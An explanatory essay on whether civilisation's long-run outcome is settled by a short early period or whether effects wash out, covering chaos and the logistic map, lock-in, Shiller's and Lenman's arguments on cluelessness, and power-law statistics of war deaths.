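# Is the long-term future set by a short period of early decisions, or do their effects average out?

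## What it means for the future to depend on early decisions

Human civilisation may last for thousands or even millions of years more, and people disagree about how much its long-run outcome depends on what happens near the beginning. The long-run outcome means the broad features of civilisation far in the future that people care about, such as who holds power, what values guide them, and how well lives go. One view is that a short early period settles these features for later generations. Another is that later events cancel or outweigh the effects of anything decided now.

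There are more than two answers to this question. The strongest case for one decisive short period rests on artificial intelligence. Some writers hold instead that the effects of an act dissipate among countless other events. Others think that nearly every act changes the far future completely, but in ways nobody can foresee or steer. Still others hold that structural forces such as geography, technology and competition decide the outcome whatever individuals do.

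The answer matters to anyone choosing between acting now and waiting. For example, a foundation that wants to benefit people in the far future can spend its endowment this decade, perhaps on shaping the rules for a powerful new technology, or invest it for a century and leave its successors more money and knowledge. The foundation loses little by waiting if the effects of this decade's spending would fade, but if this decade settles the long-run outcome, the larger sum will arrive too late to make much difference.

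The question matters most to longtermists, who think effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) describe longtermism as "particularly concerned with ensuring that the far future goes well", which is hard to act on if nobody can predictably affect the far future. MacAskill's later essay for Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), argues that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to permanently determine the future. A foundation that waits for clear signs before acting might therefore act too late.

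### Sensitive dependence, attractors and path dependence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. A system has sensitive dependence if a tiny difference at the start grows until the later states are completely different. In the weak form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), every starting point has arbitrarily close neighbours whose paths eventually get at least some fixed distance away from its own. In the strong form, nearly all neighbours separate, and the gap between them grows exponentially.

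Sensitive dependence alone does not make chaos. A quantity that grows by 10 per cent at each step has it, since two starts a hair apart will one day lie a mile apart, yet such a quantity just heads off to infinity at a known rate. Chaos means sensitive dependence in a system that follows fixed rules and stays within bounds. Such a system keeps stretching small gaps and folding the result back into the same limited space, so nobody can predict its details for long. (Mathematicians and physicists have no agreed definition, but this is close to what most of them assume.)

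Whether a future counts as "completely different" depends on which features one compares. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, the philosopher Derek Shiller imagines someone putting down a cold drink without a coaster. In his example, the choice eventually moves billions of tons of dust but doesn't change a single government or ideology. The dispute about early decisions concerns coarse features such as governments and ideologies.

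An attractor is a state or pattern that a system moves towards and then stays in, such as a marble's resting place at the bottom of a bowl. Bramson's *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) defines the term exactly for systems that jump between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. In these systems, an attractor is either a single state that always leads back to itself, or a set of states that the system never leaves once inside and whose members it keeps revisiting. A system can therefore keep changing while in an attractor, as would an economy that swung between boom and slump forever.

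A process is path dependent when its final state depends on which events happened early and could easily have been different. Social scientists define the term differently, and Bramson reviews several versions. For James Mahoney, a path-dependent sequence is sensitive to its early events, at least some of those events can't be explained by what came before, and a kind of inertia then carries the sequence to its end. In Paul Pierson's version, early events select among several possible equilibria. It follows, as Bramson accepts, that a system with only one possible equilibrium is path independent, whatever happens before the system reaches it. Bramson also distinguishes events that only shrink the set of states a system can still reach from events that put a whole attractor, a set of states the system could settle into, out of reach. Every decision rules out some detailed futures, so the hard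 question is how often, and when, a decision rules out an attractor.

MacAskill uses the term persistent path-dependence for effects that could easily not have occurred, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and predictably change its expected value. This is more demanding than ordinary path dependence, which includes many accidents whose effects last a century and then vanish. He also uses the related concept of lock-in. Following Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, he counts a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty before that moment about how the feature would turn out in the long run, and much less after it. The world can keep changing after a lock-in. Suppose one country comes to dominate the world after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work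 people do). Its form of government might change many times afterwards, but its rise could still be a lock-in because it narrowed the range of possible long-run outcomes.

### One system that is both chaotic and regular

It is easy to suppose that a system either amplifies small differences or averages them out. The logistic map, a one-line rule that biologists use as a simple model of animal populations, does both. Take a number $x$ between 0 and 1, replace it with $4x(1-x)$, and repeat:

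$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$$

A start of 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and 0.088. For almost every start the sequence never settles down and never repeats.

A second sequence starts $10^{-10}$ higher. When the first sequence is at $x$, one step multiplies a small gap between them by about $4|1-2x|$. The gap almost quadruples when $x$ is near either end of the interval and shrinks when $x$ is near the middle. From 0.3, the first five factors are 1.6, 2.72, 0.30, 3.95 and 3.82. *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of these factors over a long run, as exactly $\ln 2$ for almost all starts, so a small gap doubles per step on average. A gap of $10^{-10}$ therefore reaches roughly $10^{-7}$ after 10 steps, $10^{-4}$ after 20 and 0.1 after 30. Since $2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion, the gap is comparable to the whole interval after about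 33 steps.

The gap stops growing at that point because the values stay within a limited range. From then on, the two sequences are no more alike than two unrelated ones, and they differ by about 0.4 on average. Measuring the starting value more accurately helps only a little. Halving the error extends the prediction by one step, and reducing it a thousandfold extends it by ten.

From a distance, though, the same rule looks very orderly. Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann proved, as *Noisy Fixed Points* (2024) recounts, that the map has a fixed long-run distribution, with density

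$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}}$$

The curve is symmetrical about 1/2, so the long-run average is 1/2. A typical sequence spends about a fifth of its time above 0.9, another fifth below 0.1, and only about 6 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. The two sequences that diverged at step 33 will both show these proportions. Some starting values are exceptions (0 stays at 0, and 3/4 stays at 3/4), but a random start has probability zero of being one.

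So even here, whether the start matters depends on which outcome someone cares about. Someone who cares about the value at step 1,000 should care a lot about the tenth decimal place of the start, but will have no idea which way to change it, while someone who cares about the average over the whole sequence can ignore the start.

### Weather, climate and more than one attractor

The atmosphere is the familiar example of sensitive dependence, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made famous with a simple model in 1963. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the limit of detailed weather prediction at about 10 days. Beyond that, historical averages predict the weather better than a detailed simulation does. Climate, meaning the statistics of weather over decades, is more predictable. Nobody can say whether it will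 rain in Paris on a given day ten years from now, but everyone expects July there to be warmer than January.

It is tempting to go on and say that individual decisions are like weather while the long-run outcome is like climate. That would follow if the system had a single attractor. A small change to the logistic map shows what happens otherwise. Let $y$ run from −1 to 1 and use the rule

$$y_{n+1} = 4y_n(1-|y_n|)$$

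A positive start behaves as before, staying positive with a long-run average that is typically 1/2. A negative start produces the mirror image, with an average of −1/2. Each half is as chaotic as the original map. But a typical start just above zero and another just below it now differ forever in their statistics as well as their details, even if only $10^{-10}$ separates them. Anywhere else, a difference that small, such as between 0.3 and 0.3 + $10^{-10}$, changes the details but not the long-run statistics.

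Real chaotic systems can behave like this. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review covering molecules to societies, says that chaotic dynamics in people often have several stable regimes, so different starting conditions can change the qualitative features and the statistics of what follows. Its evidence is much stronger for neurons than for societies, where its clearest example is traffic flow. It questions reports of chaos in financial markets, because chaos there is hard to tell from noise, and it leaves the question of whether a single person can have a lasting effect to historians.

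MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then stays in one pocket, so centuries of upheaval do not show that upheaval will continue. This seems right, but the comparison cannot show that history has stable states to settle into. That needs a separate argument.

### Averaging over futures and averaging over events

People who say that "it all averages out" may mean either of two averages. One is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The other is the average over the many events within a single history.

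The original logistic map is ergodic, which means roughly that one typical run visits every region in the same proportions as a large collection of separate runs would. An average over time therefore matches an average over many starting points. Mathematicians often use this property, and *Lyapunov exponent and natural invariant density determination of chaotic maps* (2009) uses it to replace the first average with the second.

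In the two-sided version, if the start is equally likely to be positive or negative, the average over possible futures is 0. But a typical history stays on one side, with an average over time of 1/2 in half of the cases and −1/2 in the other half.

Human history runs only once, so even if good and bad possibilities balance across all the futures still open, they may not balance in the future that actually arrives. Nor does balance within one history show that early events didn't matter. Observers in the positive half of the two-sided map could collect data for a million steps, watch every disturbance cancel out around 1/2, and conclude that nothing early had ever mattered, because they couldn't tell from their data how close to zero the sequence began.

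### Three ways for an act to wash out

The standard objection to long-run planning is that the effects of our actions "wash out", or lose their importance over the long run. People use the phrase for at least three different claims.

The simplest possibility is that the effects of an early decision fade. Shiller traces this idea to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who tentatively suggested that after enough time an act leaves only trivial changes spread over a wide area. Two courses of action would then lead to worlds of nearly equal value, just as a pond looks the same an hour after someone throws a stone into it.

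An effect can also persist while the odds of each outcome stay unchanged. Put the three of diamonds on top of a deck, shuffle fairly and draw a card. The card that comes up may well differ from the one that would have come up otherwise, but each card had one chance in 52 either way. Shiller measures such things with the probability shift, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two acts give to the same list of outcomes:

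$$\text{shift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Tossing a coin in a way that raises the chance of heads from 50 to 60 per cent has a shift of 0.1. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a well-mixed deck shifts the chances for the top card by 51/52, or about 0.98. After one fair shuffle, the shift is 0.

The remaining claim is about knowledge. James Lenman, whose argument is Shiller's starting point, held that an act that seems to do more good than harm is about as likely as not to have overwhelmingly bad consequences in the far future, and that an act that seems harmful is about as likely as not to have overwhelmingly good ones. The result is cluelessness, which means having no idea whether an act's total consequences are good or bad. One response is that if the unknown good and bad effects are equally likely and equally large, they cancel in expectation, and only the foreseeable effects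 remain in the calculation. The unknown effects will still occur and affect people.

These claims need different evidence and leave different room for research. Effects that cancel in expectation do so because we don't know which way an act pushes the future, so anyone who found out would have a reason to do it or avoid it. Research can't reveal such a direction if the act works like a fair shuffle, because then it doesn't push the future either way.

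### How much of the outcome a given date settles

Words like "decisive" do not say how decisive. A number helps. Give the long-run outcome a value $V$ on some scale, and measure today's uncertainty by its variance, the average squared distance of $V$ from its expected value. Let $I_t$ stand for what a well-informed observer would know at date $t$. (If the world is deterministic, someone who knew the present exactly would know everything, so the observer has to have ordinary limits.) The law of total variance then splits today's uncertainty in two:

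$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[V \mid I_t]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid I_t)\big]$$

The last term is the uncertainty we expect to remain at date $t$, and the term before it is the uncertainty we expect to be resolved by then. Dividing the resolved part by $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ gives the share of variance settled by date $t$, a number from 0 to 1. If the observer forgets nothing, this share cannot fall as $t$ increases, although in a particular case a surprise may leave the observer less certain than before.

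Suppose the outcome is worth either 0 or 100, with even odds today. The variance is 2,500. If the events of the next decade will move the odds to 90–10, in one direction or the other, the remaining variance will be 900, so the decade settles 64 per cent of the original variance. If they will only move the odds to 60–40, the remaining variance will be 2,400, and the decade settles 4 per cent. An act that shifted the odds for all of civilisation from even to 60–40 would be among the most important anyone ever performed, even though it would leave nearly all of the variance unsettled. MacAskill's estimate that about a third of the variance will be settled this century corresponds, in this two-outcome case, to a move from even odds to about 79–21.

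Small models show the shapes that the share can trace over time.

| What the observer wants to know | Variance at the start | How the share settled grows |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average of $y$ in the two-sided map, when the start is equally likely to be positive or negative | 1/4 | Jumps from 0 to 1 when the sign becomes known |
| Number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses | 25 | Rises by 0.01 with each toss |
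| Value of $x$ at step 100 of the logistic map, when the observer can measure each value to within $10^{-10}$ | About 1/8 | Stays near 0 until about step 67, then climbs to 1 |
| Long-run average of $x$ in the logistic map | 0 | Nothing to settle |

If one short period decides the long-run outcome, the curve for civilisation should jump during that period and stay nearly flat afterwards. If every period leaves a permanent mark of about the same size in a random direction, the curve should climb steadily, as it does for the coin tosses. If structural forces decide the outcome, there is little variance to settle. If effects fade, the curve stays low until shortly before the date in question, then rises at a pace that depends on how quickly they decay. Chaos produces the same late rise, as the value of $x$ at step 100 shows, so we cannot tell from the curve alone whether early effects have faded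 or have only become impossible to trace.

A steep curve also doesn't mean that anyone is in control. A lottery draw settles who wins, but ticket holders have no influence over it. The share also depends on the scale for $V$. A war might settle much of the uncertainty about which state leads the world but very little about how well people live a thousand years later. A steep rise this decade is therefore a reason for the foundation to spend its endowment now only if the rise is in something it cares about and its money can shift the odds in a direction it has grounds to think is good.

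## The view that effects dissipate among many other events

The consequences of an act continue indefinitely, and nobody can trace more than the first few. Anyone who judges acts by their consequences therefore has to assume that the rest would not change the judgment. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore suggested that they might not, because later events depend increasingly on circumstances that would be the same whichever act we chose. He also argued that most things of great value or harm are prominent and concentrated, so the scattered "trifling modifications" that an act eventually causes probably won't outweigh an obvious difference in the immediate results.

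Greaves observes in *Cluelessness* that Moore mostly insisted that someone had to defend an assumption of this kind for moral judgements to have any claim to be probable. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart held the view more firmly seventy years later. Greaves rejects it because even a trivial delay can change which child a couple conceives, and the effects then include everything that child goes on to do.

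Moore's reasoning also has a gap, because an event with many causes can still depend completely on each of them. For example, if someone tosses 100 coins, all of them contribute to whether the number of heads is even, and turning over any one reverses the answer. Shiller thinks births are like this, since each person exists only because a long series of earlier meetings happened exactly as they did, and Lenman built his case for cluelessness on that fact.

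The same coins suggest a way to defend Moore, though. If you place one coin by hand and toss the other 99 fairly, then for any given result of those tosses, the way you placed your coin determines whether the total number of heads is even. But the chance of an even number is exactly 1/2 whichever way up you placed it. Shiller argues in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* that ordinary acts affect the far future in roughly this way, changing what happens without changing the odds of each broad kind of outcome.

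### Shiller's argument

Shiller focuses on routine acts that change which people come to exist. Setting two friends up on a blind date can do this directly. Buying a different cereal can do it indirectly, by changing a roommate's breakfast, then the roommate's dinner plans, and eventually the moment at which some other couple conceives a child. He reasons that if even these acts barely change the probabilities of different far futures, the same is probably true of most other acts.

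He counts only coarse social and moral features of the future. Buying a certain cereal would have massive effects if it changed the chance of a genocide in the next century by 0.02, but not if it changed that chance by $10^{-20}$.

1. A large random sample tends to resemble the population it comes from.
2. Every act closes off some futures and leaves others open. After a routine act, the open futures have the mix of social and moral features that we would expect from a random draw out of all the futures open before.
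3. If chance events are common enough, each act leaves an enormous number of futures open.
4. The futures open after a routine act therefore almost certainly resemble the whole earlier set, and so do the futures open after an alternative act.
5. Two sets that closely resemble the same population also resemble each other, so the choice between the acts produces only a tiny probability shift.

The act, the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world determine which of these futures remain, so the selection isn't literally random. Shiller needs only a selection that is as free of bias as a random one, and he gives an example from polling. A pollster could survey the first thousand people whose social security numbers appear in the digits of pi. The procedure isn't random, but it should work as well as a lottery for a survey of political opinion, because people's politics are unrelated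 to where their numbers appear in pi. Knowing one person's opinion also must not help us predict the others in the sample, except through what it reveals about the population as a whole.

Shiller gives three reasons for treating the open futures like such a sample. One is that acts affect the distant future through coincidences. When someone shakes a cup of dice, each die's starting position affects the result only through collisions with all the others. A small change to one die therefore changes the outcome unpredictably, without making any number more likely.

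Another argument is that an act affects the far future only through a long chain of later events, many of which can redirect history as much as the act itself could. Any bias with a continuing chance of dissolving or reversing will probably do so eventually.

Shiller's remaining reason is that a bias would have to persist across histories that have little in common. In Lenman's example, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman around 100 BC, and Hitler turns out to be one of her descendants. Sparing her would have made a genocidal dictator in the twentieth century more likely only if her survival favoured such a figure on average across all the histories that might have followed, including ones in which the Sasanian empire spreads across Africa and Manichaeism overtakes Christianity in Europe. Unless she was genetically unusual, her possible descendants would be about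 as varied as the people who would have lived instead.

### Counting the possible futures

A sample of 500 voters is large enough to estimate the share who favour one of two parties, but it would be useless for estimating the shares of a billion categories. Shiller therefore has to show that the futures an act leaves open far outnumber the kinds of future we care about, and he gives rough estimates of both numbers.

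| What Shiller counts | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Levels of total value in a future with a quintillion lives | $10^{31}$ |
| Orders of one deck of cards | $10^{67}$ |
| Genetic combinations for one year's births, with the parents fixed | $10^{1.8\text{ billion}}$ |
| Socially distinct futures over the next 10,000 years | $10^{100\text{ billion}}$ |
| Joint orders if seven billion people each shuffle a deck | $10^{469\text{ billion}}$ |

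To count levels of value, he rates each second of a life on a scale from −2,000 to 2,000. An eighty-year life then has about $10^{13}$ possible totals, and a quintillion lives together have about $10^{31}$. If each order of a single shuffled deck leads to a different future, there are about $10^{36}$ futures for every level of value.

The number of socially distinct futures is much larger, because it matters which society has which features and when. Shiller assumes a million societies, each of which can take any of $10^{10}$ forms and change every year for 10,000 years. That gives $10^{10}$ multiplied by itself ten billion times, or $10^{100\text{ billion}}$ futures. If seven billion people each shuffled a deck of cards once, there would still be $10^{369\text{ billion}}$ times as many possible results. Other chance events would also be enough. If each person were involved in one 50/50 event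 a month, and each event led to one of two different histories, the number of possible histories would exceed the number of socially distinct futures in about four years.

Statistics turns these counts into an estimate of the probability shift. For two independent random samples of $N$ futures each, spread evenly over $K$ kinds, the shift between them is typically about

$$0.56\sqrt{K/N}$$

when $N$ is much larger than $K$. With $K = 10^{31}$ and $N = 10^{67}$, this comes to less than $10^{-18}$. With a shuffle by everyone alive, it would be unimaginably smaller.

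But a large number of possible futures doesn't make an act's effects average out if the act gave those futures something in common. Take the two-sided logistic map, in which a positive start leads to an average of 1/2 and a negative start to −1/2. Suppose that a coin toss at each step alters the tenth decimal place but never the sign. After 1,000 steps there are about $10^{301}$ possible sequences of tosses. All of them keep the starting sign, so the shift in the average between a positive and a negative start is still 1, the largest possible. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that the open futures are like a random sample, and much less on how many there are.

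### What the argument leaves out

Shiller's argument requires genuine chance, meaning probabilities that belong to the laws of nature and don't just reflect our ignorance. In a deterministic world, the results of the other 99 coins are in effect already settled, so turning yours over is certain to reverse the answer. Someone who couldn't see the other coins would still give even odds whether or not you turned yours over. That would show only that unknown effects cancel in expectation, which is a weaker claim than Shiller's. He regards genuine chance as unproven but plausible enough to take seriously.

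Chance in nature is also not enough unless it affects large events. Shiller uses his opponents' own premise to argue that it does. If history is as sensitive as they believe, the order of a shuffled deck can change it too, so chance has countless ways to affect it.

Even then, chance may reduce an act's influence without removing it. Suppose the two-sided map is about to start from zero, but a random disturbance first moves it to a point in a band 0.0001 wide, with every point equally likely. Moving the centre of the band up by $10^{-10}$ raises the chance of a positive history by one in a million. If a quintillion lives would go well on the positive side and none would on the other, that shift is worth a trillion good lives in expectation, at least to someone who knows which way to push. A shift of $10^{-22}$ would be worth a single life. A very small shift can therefore matter if the stakes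 are large enough, and how small it can be depends on how much randomness there is near the boundary.

Shiller's conclusion also covers only routine acts. He says that "some special actions surely do have such an effect" on the odds of the far future, and that these effects may continue indefinitely. Human extinction is the clearest example of a lasting effect, because no later events could bring people back. An act that made extinction more likely would shift a wide range of possible futures in the same direction. Shiller thinks routine acts are unlikely to have irreversible effects, since we can foresee none and seldom find any in hindsight. This presumption is reasonable for an act like buying cereal, but it gives little guidance about founding a state or releasing a new technology.

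A short period could also be decisive even if no routine act in it shifts the odds, just as a lottery draw is decisive for the ticket holders. Shiller's argument addresses how much one act changes the odds, but not how much of the long-run outcome will be settled by chance this century or whether later events could undo that result.

### Averaging within one history

Some people have a simpler reason for expecting the effects of early decisions to average out. They think history contains so many wars, inventions, elections and accidents, some good and some bad, that no single one can make much difference to the overall result. The mathematics behind this idea is the law of large numbers.

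Let $X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n$ be the effects of $n$ events, each with expected value $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the effects are independent, their variances add, so the total has variance $n\sigma^2$. The average is the total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X_n) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The chance that the average misses $\mu$ by more than a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sigma^2/(n\varepsilon^2)$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. If heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, the average of 10,000 coin tosses typically lies within about 0.01 of zero.

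The total, by contrast, is typically tens of points away from zero after the same 10,000 tosses, and its spread, 100 at that point, keeps growing with the square root of the number of tosses. Greaves uses this to argue against the idea that an act's many unforeseeable effects will nearly all cancel. Some cancellation is almost certain, but the combined effect of many independent steps tends to grow. Averaging is therefore reassuring only if the long-run outcome depends on something like an average, rather than on a running total such as the number of species that people have driven extinct.

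Even an average may fail to settle down if the events are correlated. If every pair of events has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X_n) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding more events shrinks only the part divided by $n$, so the standard deviation of the average never falls below $\sqrt{\rho}$ times that of a single event. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice between any two events, but it keeps the standard deviation of the average above about 22% of a single event's.

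| Number of events | Spread of the average if independent | Spread if every pair has correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.381 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.244 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.226 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.224 |

A million slightly correlated events can average out no better than 20 independent ones. Events are usually correlated because they share a cause. Averaging cancels the part of each event's effect that comes from its own circumstances, but not the part that comes from a condition all the events share. The effect of an early decision that sets a lasting condition, such as which language or legal system later generations inherit, could therefore survive any amount of averaging. But the law of large numbers still holds if the correlation between events fades quickly enough as they get further apart in time.

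Averaging can also fail because a few events are far larger than the rest. In a power-law distribution, the probability density of an event of size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ above some minimum size. The variance is infinite if $\alpha$ is 3 or less, and the mean is infinite too if $\alpha$ is 2 or less. When the mean is infinite, the average of the events so far never settles on a fixed value, because an event large enough to raise it again eventually occurs.

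The computer scientist Aaron Clauset illustrates heavy tails with human height in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). If Americans' heights followed a power law with the real average of about 1.7 metres, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would see long runs of tiny people, then a giant whose height alone changed the average.

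### War deaths as a test

Wars are a good test of whether effects average out because they are numerous, historians have tried to count their dead, and many people have worked to prevent them. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson began the statistical study of wars in the middle of the twentieth century. According to American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002), he tried to count every death caused by a deliberate act of another person from about 1820 to 1950, from murders to world wars. The two world wars account for about 36 million of these deaths, or some 60 per cent, so the larger of the two must account for at least 30 per cent.

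Richardson's list contains 315 conflicts that each caused about 300 deaths or more. If their sizes had followed an exponential distribution, in which very large values are rare, the largest conflict would typically have caused about 2 per cent of the total deaths.

Clauset updated Richardson's analysis in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. His 2019 chapter presents the same results. Recorded battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 in the Second World War. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, a power law with an exponent of 1.53 fits well. Because the exponent is below 2, the fitted distribution has no finite mean. Under this law, wars above a given death toll are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll, and each tenfold band of sizes contributes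 roughly three times as many deaths as the band below it. In a long series of such wars, total deaths would on average be about 2.1 times the deaths in the largest war.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over a much longer period, from AD 1 to 2015. Each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. One of their tests divides the size of the largest conflict by the total for all of them. If the mean is finite, this ratio should fall towards zero as the data accumulate, but they found no sign that it did. They estimated a tail parameter of about 1.5, and on their scale any value of 1 or more implies an infinite mean. This is equivalent to an exponent of about 1.67 on Clauset's scale, and implies that the total is on average about three times the size of the largest conflict.

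No war can kill more people than there are, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb transform the data to include this limit. They adjust each death toll to the modern population and look at conflicts above 145,000 adjusted deaths. The recorded average is about 17.7 million deaths, but the average they infer from the shape of the tail is about 36.9 million. The law of large numbers therefore applies to wars in principle, but two thousand years contain too few wars to make the recorded average reliable.

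The records are poor as well. Estimates of the death toll from the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb varied the figures within such ranges, and their estimate of the tail hardly changed. But which war ranks first depends on whether deaths are measured in absolute numbers or as a share of the world's population. The Second World War killed the most people, about 73 million by their middle estimate. China's Three Kingdoms conflict killed about 38 million, but that was 19 per cent of everyone alive, equivalent to more than 1.3 billion people in 2015.

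The pattern may be different within a single war. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* reports exponents for individual deadly events in those two wars, mostly between 2.5 and 3.5, a range in which the mean exists. The paper describes the statistical support as weak, but the result suggests that attacks within a war may average out better than wars do across history.

Although wars vary so much in size, the odds of a large one appear to have been steady. Clauset compared the record with a model in which the rate of new wars and the distribution of their sizes never change. Ten large wars, defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. The model gives a 62 per cent chance of five or fewer large wars in a 64-year period, so the low number since 1940 is not strong evidence that the world became more peaceful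 after 1945, though many people take it that way. The model also gives a 43 per cent chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any century.

If Shiller's argument applied to the decisions that start and prevent wars, we would expect this steadiness. States, weapons, trade, population and efforts to keep the peace all changed enormously over these two centuries, without any clear change in the odds. Clauset concludes in his paper that, in the longer term, the international system "moderates the impact that individuals or coalitions can have" (quoted in University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). But steady odds don't make the results of one history average out, because the same unchanging process can produce a century with a world war or a century without one, and the two are very different to live through.

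The evidence for steady odds is also weaker than it looks. With only 95 wars, a moderate decline would be hard to detect, and Clauset estimates that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance. He also suggests that opposite trends may have offset each other, with Europe becoming more peaceful while wars became more common in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

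Wars are also not clearly independent of one another. Richardson found a slight hint that an ongoing war makes a new one more likely. In *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) examined 2,369 intervals between successive conflicts of the same two states, including disputes that stopped short of war. If each pair had the same constant risk of conflict, the intervals would follow an exponential distribution. Intervals from about 250 days to 55 years fit a power law much better. This could mean that a conflict affects the two states' risk of another for a long time. It could also come partly from combining conflict-prone pairs with peaceful ones, since a mixture of different constant risks can look like a power law. In either case, the same pairs tend to fight again, even though the dates of all the world's wars together look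 random.

Deaths are only a rough guide to long-run importance. The MIT Press Reader's *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History* lists the wars since 1800 that had a lasting effect on world history, and most of them killed more than a million people. But the list is one author's judgement, and a war can transform the century after it without changing what is likely to happen over the next thousand years. The war data therefore undermine the general claim that no single event matters much within a history, but they don't show that the largest events matter forever.

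### What the view predicts

Suppose a lottery gives railway stations to 500 of 1,000 similar towns. If effects dissipate, the two groups should become more alike over time, until their incomes, politics and customs have the same averages and spread. Moore and Shiller would both expect this. On Moore's account, each town ends up close to where it would have been without the lottery. On Shiller's, a town that won a station may end up quite different from how it would have been, but it has the same chances of each kind of future as a town that lost.

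Telling these accounts apart would require running the same history repeatedly from slightly different starts, so comparing the two groups is not enough. If Moore's account is right, the runs would end up alike, whereas under Shiller's they would reach different outcomes, but in the same proportions from every start.

In both versions, the gap between the groups should be smaller after two centuries than after one. A gap that stayed the same size for many centuries would count against dissipation, unless the stations had changed something that later events could not easily undo. Ordinary decisions should rarely cause lasting differences. Where such differences occur, we should be able to trace them to irreversible changes, to conditions that many later events share, or to a few very large events. The foundation could then judge most of its grants by their foreseeable results, because their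 effects on the far future would not be worth planning for. The exceptions would be grants that help to cause or prevent one of these unusual changes.

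## The view that every moment matters and none can be steered

Shiller was answering the philosopher James Lenman, who argued in 2000 that routine acts change the far future enormously, in ways nobody can foresee. On this view, the effects of an early decision multiply instead of fading, but so do the effects of every later decision, including trivial ones such as when to leave the house.

### The bandit and the ancestor

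Lenman's main example is a bandit who spares an ancestor of Hitler. As Shiller quotes it, the bandit, Richard, has killed everyone else in a village when he finds a pregnant woman, Angie, hiding in a house that is about to burn. He lets her live on a compassionate whim, and Lenman counts Hitler's millions of victims as victims of Richard's mercy too.

Being Hitler's ancestor does not make Angie very unusual. Shiller puts the number of lines of descent between Hitler and her generation at around $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, which is far more than the number of people then alive, so the lines must run through the same people many times. Most people of that time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were probably ancestors of Hitler and of nearly every other European of his day. A farmer in the next valley could have prevented Hitler's birth as surely as Richard could, just by keeping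 a neighbour talking for a minute.

Lenman argues that an act which changes who is born in one generation also changes who is born in nearly all later ones, and that different people make a different history.

The claim about births is strong. Greaves imagines someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them delay or hurry other people by a few seconds, and some of those people conceive a different child, since each couple can produce about 70 trillion combinations of chromosomes. Each changed child later has different children, so the number of changed people at least doubles with each generation. Doubling alone would replace a population the size of today's within 33 generations, or roughly 800 years. In the logistic map, 33 doublings likewise widened a tiny gap to the whole interval. Changed people also delay and hurry everyone they meet, so the real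 spread should be much faster.

It is far less certain that different people would make a different kind of society. As Shiller points out, one population could give way to another whose members behave in much the same way. The new people would grow up with the same languages and laws, and in a country of fifty million, the proportions who are timid, devout or ambitious would hardly change. A different society is most plausible where one person holds great power, because that person's temperament can change the course of a whole state. But even Lenman's own example is open to doubt. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout for an ethics course, suggests that "maybe Hitler’s birth wasn’t a necessary condition for the Holocaust".

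Even if small acts change who is born, it doesn't follow that they change what societies are like. Everyone alive in the year 2800 could be a different person because of something you did this morning and still live under the same kind of government. Similarly, a tiny change in the two-sided logistic map rarely alters the long-run average.

Lenman himself was arguing against consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. According to the MIT handout, he reasons that Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust changed countless later births, so its total consequences are nearly impossible to know. If rightness depended on them, we could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. But we can tell, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false. The handout also notes that people often treat a chain of causes as broken when someone else makes a free choice,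 in which case Richard did not cause the Holocaust. That may settle whom to blame, but Hitler would still not have existed without Richard's mercy.

### Why no period would be special

If both steps are right, a changed birth in 1200 BC, AD 1200 or 2026 starts the same process of doubling. Each takes a few centuries to change everyone alive, and none has more influence than the others on what happens ten thousand years later, so no generation is more of a turning point than any other.

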